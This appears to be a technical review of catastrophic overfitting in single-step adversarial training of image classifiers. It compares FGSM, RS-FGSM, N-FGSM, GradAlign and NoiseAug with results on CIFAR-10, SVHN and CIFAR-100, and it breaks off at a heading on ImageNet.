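# Noise, clipping and step-size changes that prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training

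## Single-step adversarial training and how it collapses

Anyone who can compute a neural network's gradients can make it misclassify an image by shifting each pixel a few brightness levels, a change too small for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on altered images with their correct labels. Since the network changes with every update, the training program has to compute new alterations for every batch of images, and a thorough attack makes training several times slower. Single-step adversarial training uses a single gradient step instead. This often works nearly as well, but in some runs the network loses almost all its resistance to stronger attacks within about one pass over the training data, while still resisting the single-step attack. Researchers call this failure catastrophic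 overfitting.

### The training problem and its one-step approximation

Let x be an image, y its correct label, f the network with weights θ, and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. An attacker may add any perturbation δ that changes no pixel by more than ε, the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the worst allowed loss as small as possible:

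min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

The condition |δᵢ| ≤ ε applies to each pixel separately, so the allowed perturbed images fill a box centred on the original image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training. Solving the inner maximisation exactly is NP-hard for a neural network, so practical methods approximate it with an attack.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε. This cut is the projection, which many papers call clipping. PGD-n takes n such steps, which must run one after another. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed the best-known 7-step training code at about 83 hours on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs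 in ten classes.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full length:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels throughout the box, the FGSM perturbation would solve the inner problem exactly. Each pixel would contribute to the loss independently, so the best attack would push every pixel to its limit in the direction of its own gradient. FGSM training therefore depends on the loss staying nearly linear within the box, but the training objective does not enforce this.

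### One formula for the single-step attacks

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, write most single-step attacks in one general form:

δ = ψ( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + η), y)) )

Here η is the initialization, a perturbation added before computing the gradient. The step size α sets how far the gradient step moves each pixel, and ψ is either projection back into the box or the identity. Three older methods differ only in their choices of η, α and ψ.

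| Method | Initialization η | Step size α | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | zero | ε | none |
| R+FGSM | +(ε − α) or −(ε − α) for each pixel, at random | between 0 and ε, originally ε/2 | no effect, since the sum never exceeds ε |
| RS-FGSM | uniform noise between −ε and ε | 1.25ε | projection to at most ε |

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, introduced R+FGSM. They had found that a network trained with single-step attacks can learn to spoil the information in its own gradient, so that its apparent robustness is misleading. A small random step before the gradient was meant to leave the uneven patch of the loss right around the image. It made the attack stronger, but training on it gave little robustness to iterative attacks. (Notation varies here. The software library *Torchattacks* (2020) uses α for the length of the random step and ε − α for the gradient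 step.)

Wong and his colleagues revived the idea with different noise. In RS-FGSM, each pixel's perturbation starts at a random value between −ε and +ε and takes a step of 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. If it overshoots that range, projection returns it to the nearest limit. If ε is 8, the step is 10, so a perturbation that starts at +5 with a positive gradient reaches +15 and is projected back to +8. With a negative gradient, it ends at −5, inside the range. In R+FGSM at its original setting, by contrast, every pixel's perturbation ends at −ε, 0 or +ε.

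Changing the noise improved robust accuracy considerably. Wong and colleagues trained each variant with ten random seeds on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. R+FGSM averaged 34.58% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs worked and others failed. Uniform noise alone raised the mean to 72.92%. Adding a full-length step raised it to 86.21% and cut the deviation to below one point. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM from a zero start ended at 0.00% under a strong PGD attack. A uniform start gave 44.01%, and lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised this to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 gave 0.00%. The run with the 10/255 step took 12 minutes, while 7-step PGD training with the same engineering speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%.

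Why the noise helps is a matter of dispute. Wong and his colleagues thought that training examples have to cover the whole box, including its interior. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by forcing every perturbation from 10-step PGD training onto the corners of the box. Robust accuracy stayed the same, at 50.64% against 50.48%, so the interior is not needed, at least when several steps choose the corner. Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. For an image with d pixel values they derive

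E‖δ‖² = d · ( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

For α = 1.25ε this is about 0.79dε², compared with dε² for plain FGSM, so the typical length is about 89% of FGSM's. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. At a budget of 8/255, the same length corresponds to a noise-free FGSM step of about 7/255. Training with that step gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for RS-FGSM and 36.35% for full-length FGSM, all with early stopping. This is good evidence that the shorter length accounts for nearly all of RS-FGSM's advantage at this budget. It also suggests that the advantage will disappear as the budget grows.

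### What the collapse looks like

De Jorge and colleagues trained PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs (passes over the training data) at a range of budgets, with three random seeds each. The table gives clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, and robust accuracy, measured under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts at the budget used for training.

| Budget | FGSM, clean | FGSM, robust | RS-FGSM, clean | RS-FGSM, robust | PGD-10 training, robust |
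|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 91.60% | 79.35% | 92.09% | 78.64% | 79.47% |
| 4/255 | 88.77% | 67.11% | 89.69% | 66.12% | 68.29% |
| 6/255 | 85.58% | 56.33% | 87.00% | 54.87% | 58.85% |
| 8/255 | 86.41% | 0.00% | 84.05% | 46.08% | 51.33% |
| 10/255 | 82.08% | 0.00% | 85.21% | 0.00% | 45.02% |
| 12/255 | 80.60% | 0.00% | 65.22% | 0.00% | 39.93% |

At perturbation budgets up to 6/255, FGSM and RS-FGSM stay within four points of the robust accuracy of 10-step training. FGSM's robust accuracy then falls from 56.33% at 6/255 to zero at 8/255, and RS-FGSM's falls from 46.08% at 8/255 to zero at 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the budgets in between and found that RS-FGSM last succeeds at 9/255. The collapse can't be detected from clean accuracy, which for both methods is slightly higher just after the breaking point than just before it.

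The collapse is just as abrupt within a single run. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed an FGSM run at 8/255 and saw it collapse at about epoch 23, when test accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so FGSM had been almost as strong an attack as PGD. Someone who measured only FGSM accuracy would mistake the collapse for a large improvement. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports the same pattern in a new FGSM run, where accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, and finds no consistent early sign of the collapse in logs kept once per epoch.

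The linearity that FGSM relies on breaks down during the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it with gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. Gradient alignment equals 1 when the loss is linear in the box and is close to 0 when the gradients are unrelated. In the run just described, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The FGSM step then no longer points toward the damaging perturbations, and the network can fit the FGSM images without being robust anywhere else. Wong and his colleagues found that the perturbations with which PGD fools a collapsed network tend to lie between the centre and the edge of the box, whereas those that fool a network that has not collapsed lie near the edge.

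The collapse can happen even in a small, shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at a perturbation size of 10/255 with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks, so it is unclear whether the collapse happens the same way there.

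Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, a slow decline in robust accuracy on test images late in training. Robust overfitting is a gap between performance on training and test data, and it also occurs in multi-step training. After catastrophic overfitting, a network fails under PGD even on its training images, because it has overfitted to the attack used in training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compare the best saved network with the last one on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet image collection. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 20.2% to 16.12% with multi-step PGD training, and from 17.72% to 0.00% with RS-FGSM. The two kinds of overfitting may still have something in common. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that networks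 lose features shared between classes in both cases, and lose almost all of them in catastrophic overfitting.

### The breaking point moves

The budgets in the table hold for one network, one dataset and one training schedule. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, ran RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with two networks. ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, kept 46.36% accuracy under 50-step PGD. WideResNet-28-10, a deeper and much wider network, fell to 0.00%, with a clean accuracy of 80.21%. De Jorge and colleagues also found 0% for this larger network, and plain FGSM was already unreliable on it at 6/255, with a mean of 38.69% and a standard deviation of 27 points over three seeds. Architecture can also raise the budget at which training fails. With VGG-16, an older design without ResNet's shortcut connections, FGSM kept 44.0% at 8/255 and failed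 only at 10/255.

Collapse also depends on the dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, RS-FGSM reached 71.28% at 4/255 but only 0.11% at 6/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, published results conflict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw RS-FGSM collapse after three epochs while FGSM did not, whereas de Jorge and his colleagues saw FGSM end at 0.08% and RS-FGSM at about 16.5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat their experiment with other seeds, so chance may explain part of the conflict.

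Longer training can also lead to collapse. Jia and his colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 110 epochs, compared with 30 for the runs in the table. FGSM collapsed at epoch 20 and RS-FGSM at epoch 74. The final RS-FGSM network had 83.82% clean accuracy and 0.02% accuracy under 50-step PGD. The best RS-FGSM checkpoint reached only 41.26% under the same attack, less than the 30-epoch runs, probably because the collapse came before the learning rate was due to drop at epoch 100. A claim that a method prevents collapse at 8/255 is therefore incomplete without the network, dataset and training schedule.

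### Measuring robustness and cost

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after a particular attack, so it can only overstate the true robustness. PGD-50-10 runs 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and an image counts as robust only if all ten attempts fail. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no hand tuning. One of them, Square, uses no gradients, so it can expose networks that resist PGD only because their gradients are uninformative. Robust accuracy varies noticeably with the attack. Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 that did not collapse had 48.99% under PGD-10, 46.36% under PGD-50 and 42.95% under AutoAttack. Differences of one or two points between methods are therefore meaningful only under the same attack, though a collapse is visible under all of these attacks.

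De Jorge and his colleagues measure compute by counting pairs of one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. FGSM needs one pair for the attack and one for the weight update. RS-FGSM also needs two, since drawing noise and projecting take negligible time. PGD-n needs n + 1 pairs, so 7-step training should take four times as long as FGSM. Wong and his colleagues measured 105 seconds per epoch for 7-step training and 25 for FGSM. PGD-10 needs 11 pairs to FGSM's 2, or 5.5 times as much compute. The commonly stated ratio of ten counts only the attacks and leaves out the weight update.

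The usual yardstick for cheap fixes is GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed after their diagnosis. It is a regularizer, an extra term in the training loss:

1 − cos( ∇ₓ L(f(x), y), ∇ₓ L(f(x + η), y) )

with η drawn uniformly from the box. The term is small when nearby gradients point the same way, so training keeps the loss close to linear and the FGSM step stays accurate. In the experiments of de Jorge and his colleagues, FGSM with GradAlign reached 48.14% at 8/255 and still had 26.64% at 16/255, where 10-step PGD training had 32.22%. The price is a gradient of a gradient, which pass counting does not capture. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a threefold slowdown over FGSM, and the training times of Huang's and Jia's groups put it at about 2.6 and 3.5 times RS-FGSM. The weight of the extra term also needs tuning: on a longer schedule at 8/255, de Jorge and his colleagues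 had to raise it from 0.2 to 0.632 to avoid collapse.

GradAlign changes the loss but still computes the perturbation with FGSM. *SORA* (2026) treats such regularizers as one family of remedies, alongside randomization and adaptive step sizes, which both act on the perturbation itself. A fix can change several parts of the general formula: the distribution of the noise η, whether ψ projects, the step size α, or which entries of the gradient sign are used. N-FGSM, for example, draws η from a wider range and omits the projection. Other remedies leave both the loss and the formula unchanged, and the training program periodically measures robust accuracy under PGD and intervenes when it falls.

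## Larger noise without projection: how N-FGSM works

N-FGSM collapses much less often than RS-FGSM and uses the same amount of compute, even though its wider noise and lack of projection make the training perturbations larger. If RS-FGSM works by making perturbations shorter, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued, these larger perturbations ought to make collapse more likely.

### The algorithm

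For every batch of images, the training program of de Jorge and colleagues goes through four steps:

1. Draw a noise value η for each pixel, uniformly between −k and k.
2. Add the noise to the image: x_aug = x + η.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x_aug and move every pixel by α in the direction of its sign: x_adv = x_aug + α · sign(∇L(f(x_aug), y)).
4. Compute the loss on x_adv with the correct label y, and update the weights.

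In the general formula for single-step attacks, this means η is uniform on [−k, k] and ψ is the identity. The default settings are k = 2ε and α = ε. The example CIFAR-10 command in the code released by de Jorge and colleagues sets epsilon to 8, alpha to 8 and unif to 2, where unif is the noise width as a multiple of ε.

At a budget of 8/255, the noise can shift a pixel by up to 16 levels, and the gradient step adds or subtracts another 8. A training image can therefore differ from the original by up to 24 levels in any pixel, three times the budget. The attacks that measure robust accuracy at test time still stay within ε of the clean image.

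Projecting to the budget is separate from clipping pixels to the valid image range, 0 to 255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, for example, clip FGSM images to the valid range after the step, but the published N-FGSM algorithm does not. At a budget of 8/255, adding this clipping would change the perturbation only at pixels within 24 levels of black or white.

### Noise as part of the image

De Jorge and colleagues justify these changes by proposing to treat noise as data augmentation, like training on randomly cropped or mirrored copies of each image. When adversarial training uses augmentation, the attack starts from the augmented copy, and the budget limits how far it can move from that copy. If the noise likewise belongs to the image, the attack should be centred on the noisy image, so there is no reason to project back toward the clean one. The noise can also exceed the budget, which limits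 only the attack. In RS-FGSM and R+FGSM, the noise is part of the attack, so the noise and the gradient step have to share one budget.

Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020) had already described parts of this idea in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*. Their similarly named method, NFGSM, set k = α = ε and omitted projection to make the training perturbations more varied. They used it only for training, because perturbations beyond the budget could change what a person sees in the image. They also added a layer that applies learned noise to the input, because they had found that networks trained with RS-FGSM often had masked gradients and failed against attacks that don't use gradients.

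Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, arrived at the same settings for a different reason. They wanted the perturbation to follow the gradient's sign as closely as possible, and projection works against that. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, dropping the projection from RS-FGSM with α = ε raised robust accuracy from 43.57% to 47.56%, averaged over five seeds using each run's best checkpoint. It also raised the largest budget without collapse from 8/255 to 11/255. Removing the projection therefore helps even when the noise stays within the budget, but it does not prevent collapse at larger budgets.

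### What projection removes

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, with ε = α = 8 and k = 16, and the noise is +11. If the gradient is positive, the unprojected pixel goes to 111 and then to 119. With projection, the pixel ends at 108, where the noise alone would have left it, so the gradient step has no effect. If the gradient is negative, the pixel ends at 103 with or without projection. The step moves it eight levels from 111 without projection, but only five with projection, because the noise alone would have left it at 108.

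To find the average, assume that the gradient's sign is independent of the noise, and take a positive gradient (a negative one gives the mirror image). When k = 8, half of all noise values are negative and leave room for the full step of 8. The other half leave room for 8 − η, which averages 4. The overall mean is 6. When k = 16, there are four equally likely ranges:

| Noise η | Average movement due to the step, with projection |
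|---|---|
| −16 to −8 | 4 |
| −8 to 0 | 8 |
| 0 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 to 16 | 0 |

The mean is now 4, half the intended step. With α = ε, the same calculation gives a mean of ε²/k for any k of at least 2ε, so doubling the noise again to k = 32 would reduce it to 2. Earlier methods had to keep their noise small because more noise meant a smaller average step after projection. Without projection, the step is always 8.

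De Jorge and colleagues measured the same effect in whole images. They computed each perturbation twice, once from the noise alone and once with the gradient step added, and defined the effective step size as the length of the difference divided by the length of the image. The full step remained without projection, but projection shrank it and made the perturbations more like pure noise. (Length weights large movements more heavily than a plain average does. In the example, the root-mean-square movement with projection is about 6.5 for k = 8 and 5.2 for k = 16.) In training at 8/255, projection lowered robust accuracy, and lowered it more when the noise was wider.

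Projection shortens RS-FGSM's step, which may account for most of its disadvantage at this budget. With k = ε and no projection, a step of 6/255 gives 44.44% robust accuracy and a step of 8/255 gives 48.16%. RS-FGSM's nominal step is 10/255, but by the calculation above, projection reduces it to 6.9/255 on average. Interpolating between the two unprojected results gives about 46.1% for a step of that length, and RS-FGSM's measured accuracy is 46.08%. A match this close is partly luck, but it is consistent with projection reducing robustness by weakening the attack.

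### How much noise and how long a step

De Jorge and colleagues trained PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without projection, using several combinations of noise width and step size. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under PGD-50-10, averaged over three seeds.

| Noise width | α = 0.75ε | α = ε | α = 1.25ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5ε | 85.52% / 44.14% | 81.54% / 47.93% | 82.81% / 0.00% |
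| k = ε | 85.03% / 44.44% | 81.57% / 48.16% | 77.32% / 49.68% |
| k = 2ε | 84.49% / 44.44% | 80.58% / 48.12% | 76.49% / 49.77% |

As long as training does not collapse, robust accuracy depends almost entirely on the step size. It rises from about 44% to 48% to 50% as the step lengthens, while quadrupling the noise at a fixed step size changes it by less than half a percentage point. Longer steps need more noise to prevent collapse. At a step size of α = 1.25ε, robust accuracy falls to 0% with noise of k = 0.5ε but not with k = ε. At α = 1.5ε, it falls to 0% even with k = ε.

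Raising the step from ε to 1.25ε adds about a point and a half of robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by more than four points, so De Jorge and colleagues kept α = ε as the default. They chose k = 2ε because larger perturbation budgets need wider noise. The table does not show this, because k = 0.5ε is already enough there for a step of ε.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) appeared in the same month as N-FGSM. It simplified GradAlign, the regularizer that makes gradients at clean and noisy points agree, in two stages. Niu, Zhang and colleagues first aligned the network's outputs for attacked clean images and attacked noisy images, and training took about half as long as with GradAlign. They then dropped the alignment and put increasing weight on the ordinary loss for attacked noisy images. Collapse became less likely as that weight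 grew, and with all the weight on the noisy images, the network did as well as with alignment.

They named the result NoiseAug. It adds noise to the image, then takes an FGSM step limited to ε around the noisy image. The step starts at the noisy image, so a step of length ε never exceeds this limit, and NoiseAug is in effect N-FGSM with k = 3ε. The table gives clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different noise widths.

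| Uniform noise width | 8/255, clean | 8/255, robust | 16/255, clean | 16/255, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 81.82% | 47.10% | 61.02% | 16.36% |
| 2ε | 81.30% | 47.74% | 62.10% | 28.30% |
| 3ε | 80.54% | 48.16% | 59.18% | 29.40% |
| 4ε | 78.76% | 47.00% | 57.94% | 28.56% |

At 8/255, every noise width works. At 16/255, noise of width ε gives a mean robust accuracy of 16.36% with a standard deviation of 13 points, which indicates that some runs collapsed and others did not. Doubling the width raises the mean to 28.30% and lowers the standard deviation to 0.21 points. Widening the noise further changes robust accuracy little and reduces clean accuracy. The useful range is wide, so the default of 2ε is reasonable and needs no fine tuning at these two budgets.

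The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters. A uniform distribution on [−k, k] has a standard deviation of k/√3. When de Jorge and colleagues replaced it with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, robust accuracy changed by at most 0.22 points in any cell of their grid, and the same cell collapsed with both distributions. Niu and colleagues obtained 28.74% at 16/255 from Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε, where uniform noise of width ε was unreliable. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation 1.73 times as large as that of the uniform noise, so this comparison does not show that the Gaussian shape is better. Gaussian noise is also unbounded, so stable training does not depend on a hard bound on the perturbation.

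### Neither ingredient works alone

N-FGSM trains on larger perturbations than the test attack uses, but two experiments by de Jorge and colleagues suggest that this alone does not explain its success. In the first, they removed the noise and lengthened the FGSM step, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was zero even for large values of α. In the second, they trained other single-step methods at a budget of 12/255 and tested them at 8/255. RS-FGSM's robust accuracy fell from 46.08% to 0%. GradAlign's rose from 48.14% to 50.6%, but its clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.29%. N-FGSM behaved much like GradAlign when they enlarged its training budget in the same way, so training at a larger budget is a separate change that raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy.

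Noise without a gradient step is not enough either. Networks trained on images with uniform noise alone became more robust to very small adversarial perturbations, but the benefit faded as the perturbation budget grew. Random perturbations also reduced clean accuracy much less than adversarial perturbations of comparable size, because the effects of random pixel changes on the loss mostly cancel, whereas those of an FGSM step add up. This explains why N-FGSM can train on such large perturbations and still reach 80.58% clean accuracy at 8/255, close to the 80.71% reached by 10-step PGD training.

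The gradient also has to be computed at the point where the step begins. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used RS-FGSM to test whether varied perturbations prevent collapse. They drew two noise vectors, added the step to the first, and computed the gradient at a mixture of the two. The larger the second vector's share, the earlier training collapsed, although the perturbations were about equally varied before the collapse. They therefore rejected the idea that variety prevents collapse. The result also supports centring the attack on the noisy image, since a gradient from a different noisy copy is a worse guide to the loss along the step.

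Further evidence comes from an experiment in which Niu and colleagues added RS-FGSM's random start to NoiseAug, which already adds noise to the image. Robust accuracy fell from 48.16% to 46.36% at 8/255 and from 29.40% to 25.84% at 16/255, while clean accuracy rose. The image noise had already prevented the collapse, so the random start only weakened the attack by using part of the budget available to the gradient step.

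### The dispute over length

Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote that randomness "is not important per se". If short perturbations fully explained RS-FGSM's success, a method with longer perturbations should suffer catastrophic overfitting sooner.

The expected length of an N-FGSM perturbation is easy to work out. For a single pixel the perturbation is η + αs, where s is the gradient's sign, +1 or −1. Its square is

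(η + αs)² = η² + 2αηs + α²

since s² = 1. The average of η² over a uniform distribution on [−k, k] is k²/3. The middle term averages zero if the sign is independent of the noise, because positive and negative values of η are equally likely. Adding up d pixel values gives

E‖δ‖² = d · ( k²/3 + α² )

With k = 2ε and α = ε, this is d(4/3 + 1)ε², or (7/3)dε². More than half of it comes from the noise.

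| Method, at default settings | Expected squared length | Typical length relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | (101/128)dε² | 0.89 |
| FGSM | dε² | 1.00 |
| N-FGSM | (7/3)dε² | 1.53 |

In their proof, de Jorge and colleagues implicitly assume the same independence, because they treat the noise as uniform whatever the gradient's sign. This is reasonable while the loss is nearly linear, since adding noise to the image then barely changes the gradient. They also estimated the lengths by random sampling, and the estimates were very close to the formulas.

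N-FGSM perturbations are thus about 1.7 times as long as those of RS-FGSM, yet they cause fewer collapses. Measuring length from the noisy image, where N-FGSM computes the gradient and the linear approximation starts, does not support the length explanation either. The N-FGSM step then has a squared length of exactly dε², the same as the FGSM step measured from the clean image. FGSM collapses at 8/255 and N-FGSM does not, although N-FGSM's perturbation is no shorter than FGSM's from either starting point.

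Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had already found that perturbation length could not be the only factor. They computed RS-FGSM perturbations with different step sizes, then lengthened each one to match the FGSM perturbation, so that only the direction varied. Larger steps turn the perturbation away from the random noise and toward the sign of the gradient. The table gives the robust accuracy of the final networks.

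| Step size before stretching | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25ε | 34.23% | 19.19% |
| 0.5ε | 36.36% | 18.96% |
| 0.75ε | 36.4% | 0.04% |
| ε | 10.09% | 0% |
| FGSM | 0% | 0% |

All perturbations in a column have the same length, but only those closer to random noise avoid collapse, and at the larger budget they have to be closer still. However, a perturbation that is mostly noise is a weak attack, so among the best checkpoints at 8/255, the smallest step gave 34.05%, compared with 43.8% for a step of 0.75ε. N-FGSM avoids much of this trade-off by combining a large random part with the full gradient step, which is possible only because the total perturbation may exceed the budget.

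Shortening the step prevents collapse in some settings, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion were right about part of the effect. How short the step has to be depends on the training schedule. In their runs with early stopping, a noise-free step of 7/255 worked. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs and evaluated the final networks. Robust accuracy was 36.38% with a step of 5/255 but collapsed to 0.11% with a step of 6/255. A short step also trains the network against a weaker attack than it will face.

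### Noise as implicit smoothing

A more promising explanation is that noise keeps the loss close to linear. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around test images at the end of training, along the FGSM direction and one random direction. The loss surfaces were strongly distorted for networks trained with FGSM and RS-FGSM, but nearly flat for N-FGSM and GradAlign, although only GradAlign has a loss term designed to produce this. R+FGSM's random step was meant to escape the region around an image where the loss is uneven, but according to de Jorge and colleagues, the noise in N-FGSM prevents that region from forming.

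They also tracked the size of the gradient with respect to the pixels, averaged over the test set. It rose by several orders of magnitude when FGSM and RS-FGSM collapsed, but stayed low for N-FGSM and 10-step PGD training. The perturbations from these last two methods also remained more consistent. For each test image, the group collected the perturbations from several epochs and counted how many independent directions explained 90% of their variance. N-FGSM had the highest count at the start of training, as one would expect from its noise. After the collapse, the counts for FGSM and RS-FGSM rose well above those for N-FGSM and PGD.

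This evidence alone cannot establish the cause, because distorted loss surfaces and large gradients accompany collapse, and any method that avoids collapse would do well on both measures. Niu and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, adding noise during standard training, where there is no attack and therefore no catastrophic overfitting. Gradient alignment normally declines during standard training, but it stayed clearly higher throughout when the images were noisy. Noise therefore makes the loss more linear even when there is no collapse to prevent.

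A classical approximation suggests how. If the noise is small, the average loss on noisy copies of an image is about

L(x) + (k²/6) · Σᵢ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

because each pixel's noise has a variance of k²/3 and the terms of first order cancel. Training on noisy images therefore penalises curvature, and doubling k makes the penalty four times as strong. For squared-error loss, Chris Bishop showed in 1995 that the extra term acts as a penalty on the squared gradients of the network's outputs, which discourages outputs that change quickly. De Jorge and colleagues cite this result in support of implicit smoothing. It is only a rough guide here, since shifts of up to 16 levels may be too large for a second-order approximation and image classifiers rarely train on squared error.

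Niu and colleagues repeated the four-filter experiment on a small network, and neither GradAlign nor training on noisy images produced the noise-amplifying edge detector that appears under plain FGSM. They argue that a network trained on noisy images has to become less sensitive to noise, because a filter that amplifies it would raise the training loss. In a deep network, they compared the internal features and gradients of clean images with those of noisy copies. Both methods kept these more similar than plain FGSM did at every stage they measured.

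The smoothing explanation also applies more narrowly to noise, not to data augmentation in general. Niu and colleagues tried three other strong augmentations at 16/255: Cutout, which blanks out part of an image; Mixup, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. All three ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, compared with 29.40% for noise, and none raised gradient alignment. They did reduce robust overfitting, which noise hardly affected. Treating noise as augmentation is a good argument for centring the attack on the noisy image, but it does not explain why noise prevents catastrophic overfitting.

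Smoothing does not yet explain all the results. RS-FGSM also trains on noisy images but still collapses once ε reaches 10/255, and N-FGSM with k = ε avoids collapse with a step of 1.25ε but not with 1.5ε. A complete theory would predict how much noise a given step needs, but the second-order approximation does not provide this threshold. De Jorge and colleagues chose k = 2ε because it worked in most of their experiments.

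## Where N-FGSM holds and where its default settings fail

De Jorge and colleagues tested N-FGSM on small images in 44 combinations of dataset, network and perturbation budget. The default noise (k = 2ε) and step size (α = ε) prevented catastrophic overfitting in 40 of them. In the other four, all at budgets of 10/255 or more, they had to widen the noise or shorten the step. Other researchers later found that N-FGSM can collapse with larger budgets, longer training or other networks.

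### Results on small images

De Jorge and colleagues trained PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which has photographs similar to CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes. The budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and from 2/255 to 12/255 on SVHN, in steps of 2/255. Training lasted 30 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 15 on SVHN. The table gives means over three seeds, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-50-10.

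| Dataset and budget | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, robust | GradAlign, robust | PGD-10 training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 88.44% | 67.09% | 67.13% | 68.29% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80.58% | 48.12% | 48.14% | 51.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 71.46% | 36.43% | 34.51% | 39.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 63.18% | 27.67% | 26.64% | 32.22% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 54.90% | 26.46% | 25.80% | 28.55% |
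| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 37.91% | 14.34% | 13.62% | 16.59% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 89.56% | 45.63% | 43.85% | 53.95% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 81.48% | 26.13% | 23.62% | 37.65% |

On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM ties with GradAlign under PGD-50-10 at 8/255 and leads by one point at 16/255, using about a third of the training compute. Accuracies are lower under AutoAttack, but the two methods remain close. At 8/255, N-FGSM has 44.36% and GradAlign 44.11%. At 16/255, they have 19.00% and 18.40%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of N-FGSM's result. N-FGSM's accuracy is about four points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50-10 at 8/255 and almost nine points lower at 16/255, so PGD-50-10 overstates robustness more at the larger budget.

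The gap in robust accuracy between N-FGSM and PGD-10 training also grows with the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 it is 3.2 points at 8/255 and 4.6 points at 16/255, and on SVHN it reaches 11.5 points at 12/255. A network can therefore avoid catastrophic overfitting and still be much less robust than one trained with multiple steps. De Jorge and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the size of the perturbation box, which ten steps can search more thoroughly than one. Clean accuracy differs by at most 1.5 points in every row, so N-FGSM's only advantage is that it takes less compute. PGD-10 training takes 5.5 times as much, which is a lot for a gain of about 3 points on CIFAR-10 but may be justified for 11.5 points on SVHN.

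Adding a second gradient step prevents catastrophic overfitting less reliably than wide noise does. PGD-2 training, with steps of ε/2, takes 1.5 times as much compute as N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 49.58% robust accuracy, a point and a half more than N-FGSM. But at 14/255 its mean fell to 22.89%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, because some runs collapsed. On SVHN, it was already unreliable at 8/255.

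N-FGSM also avoided collapse with VGG-16, where it kept 25.72% robust accuracy at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. De Jorge and colleagues also tested budgets that limit the overall size of the perturbation (its ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm) rather than the change to each pixel. N-FGSM did not collapse under these budgets, while FGSM did, though mostly at budgets larger than researchers usually test.

### ImageNet needed different settings

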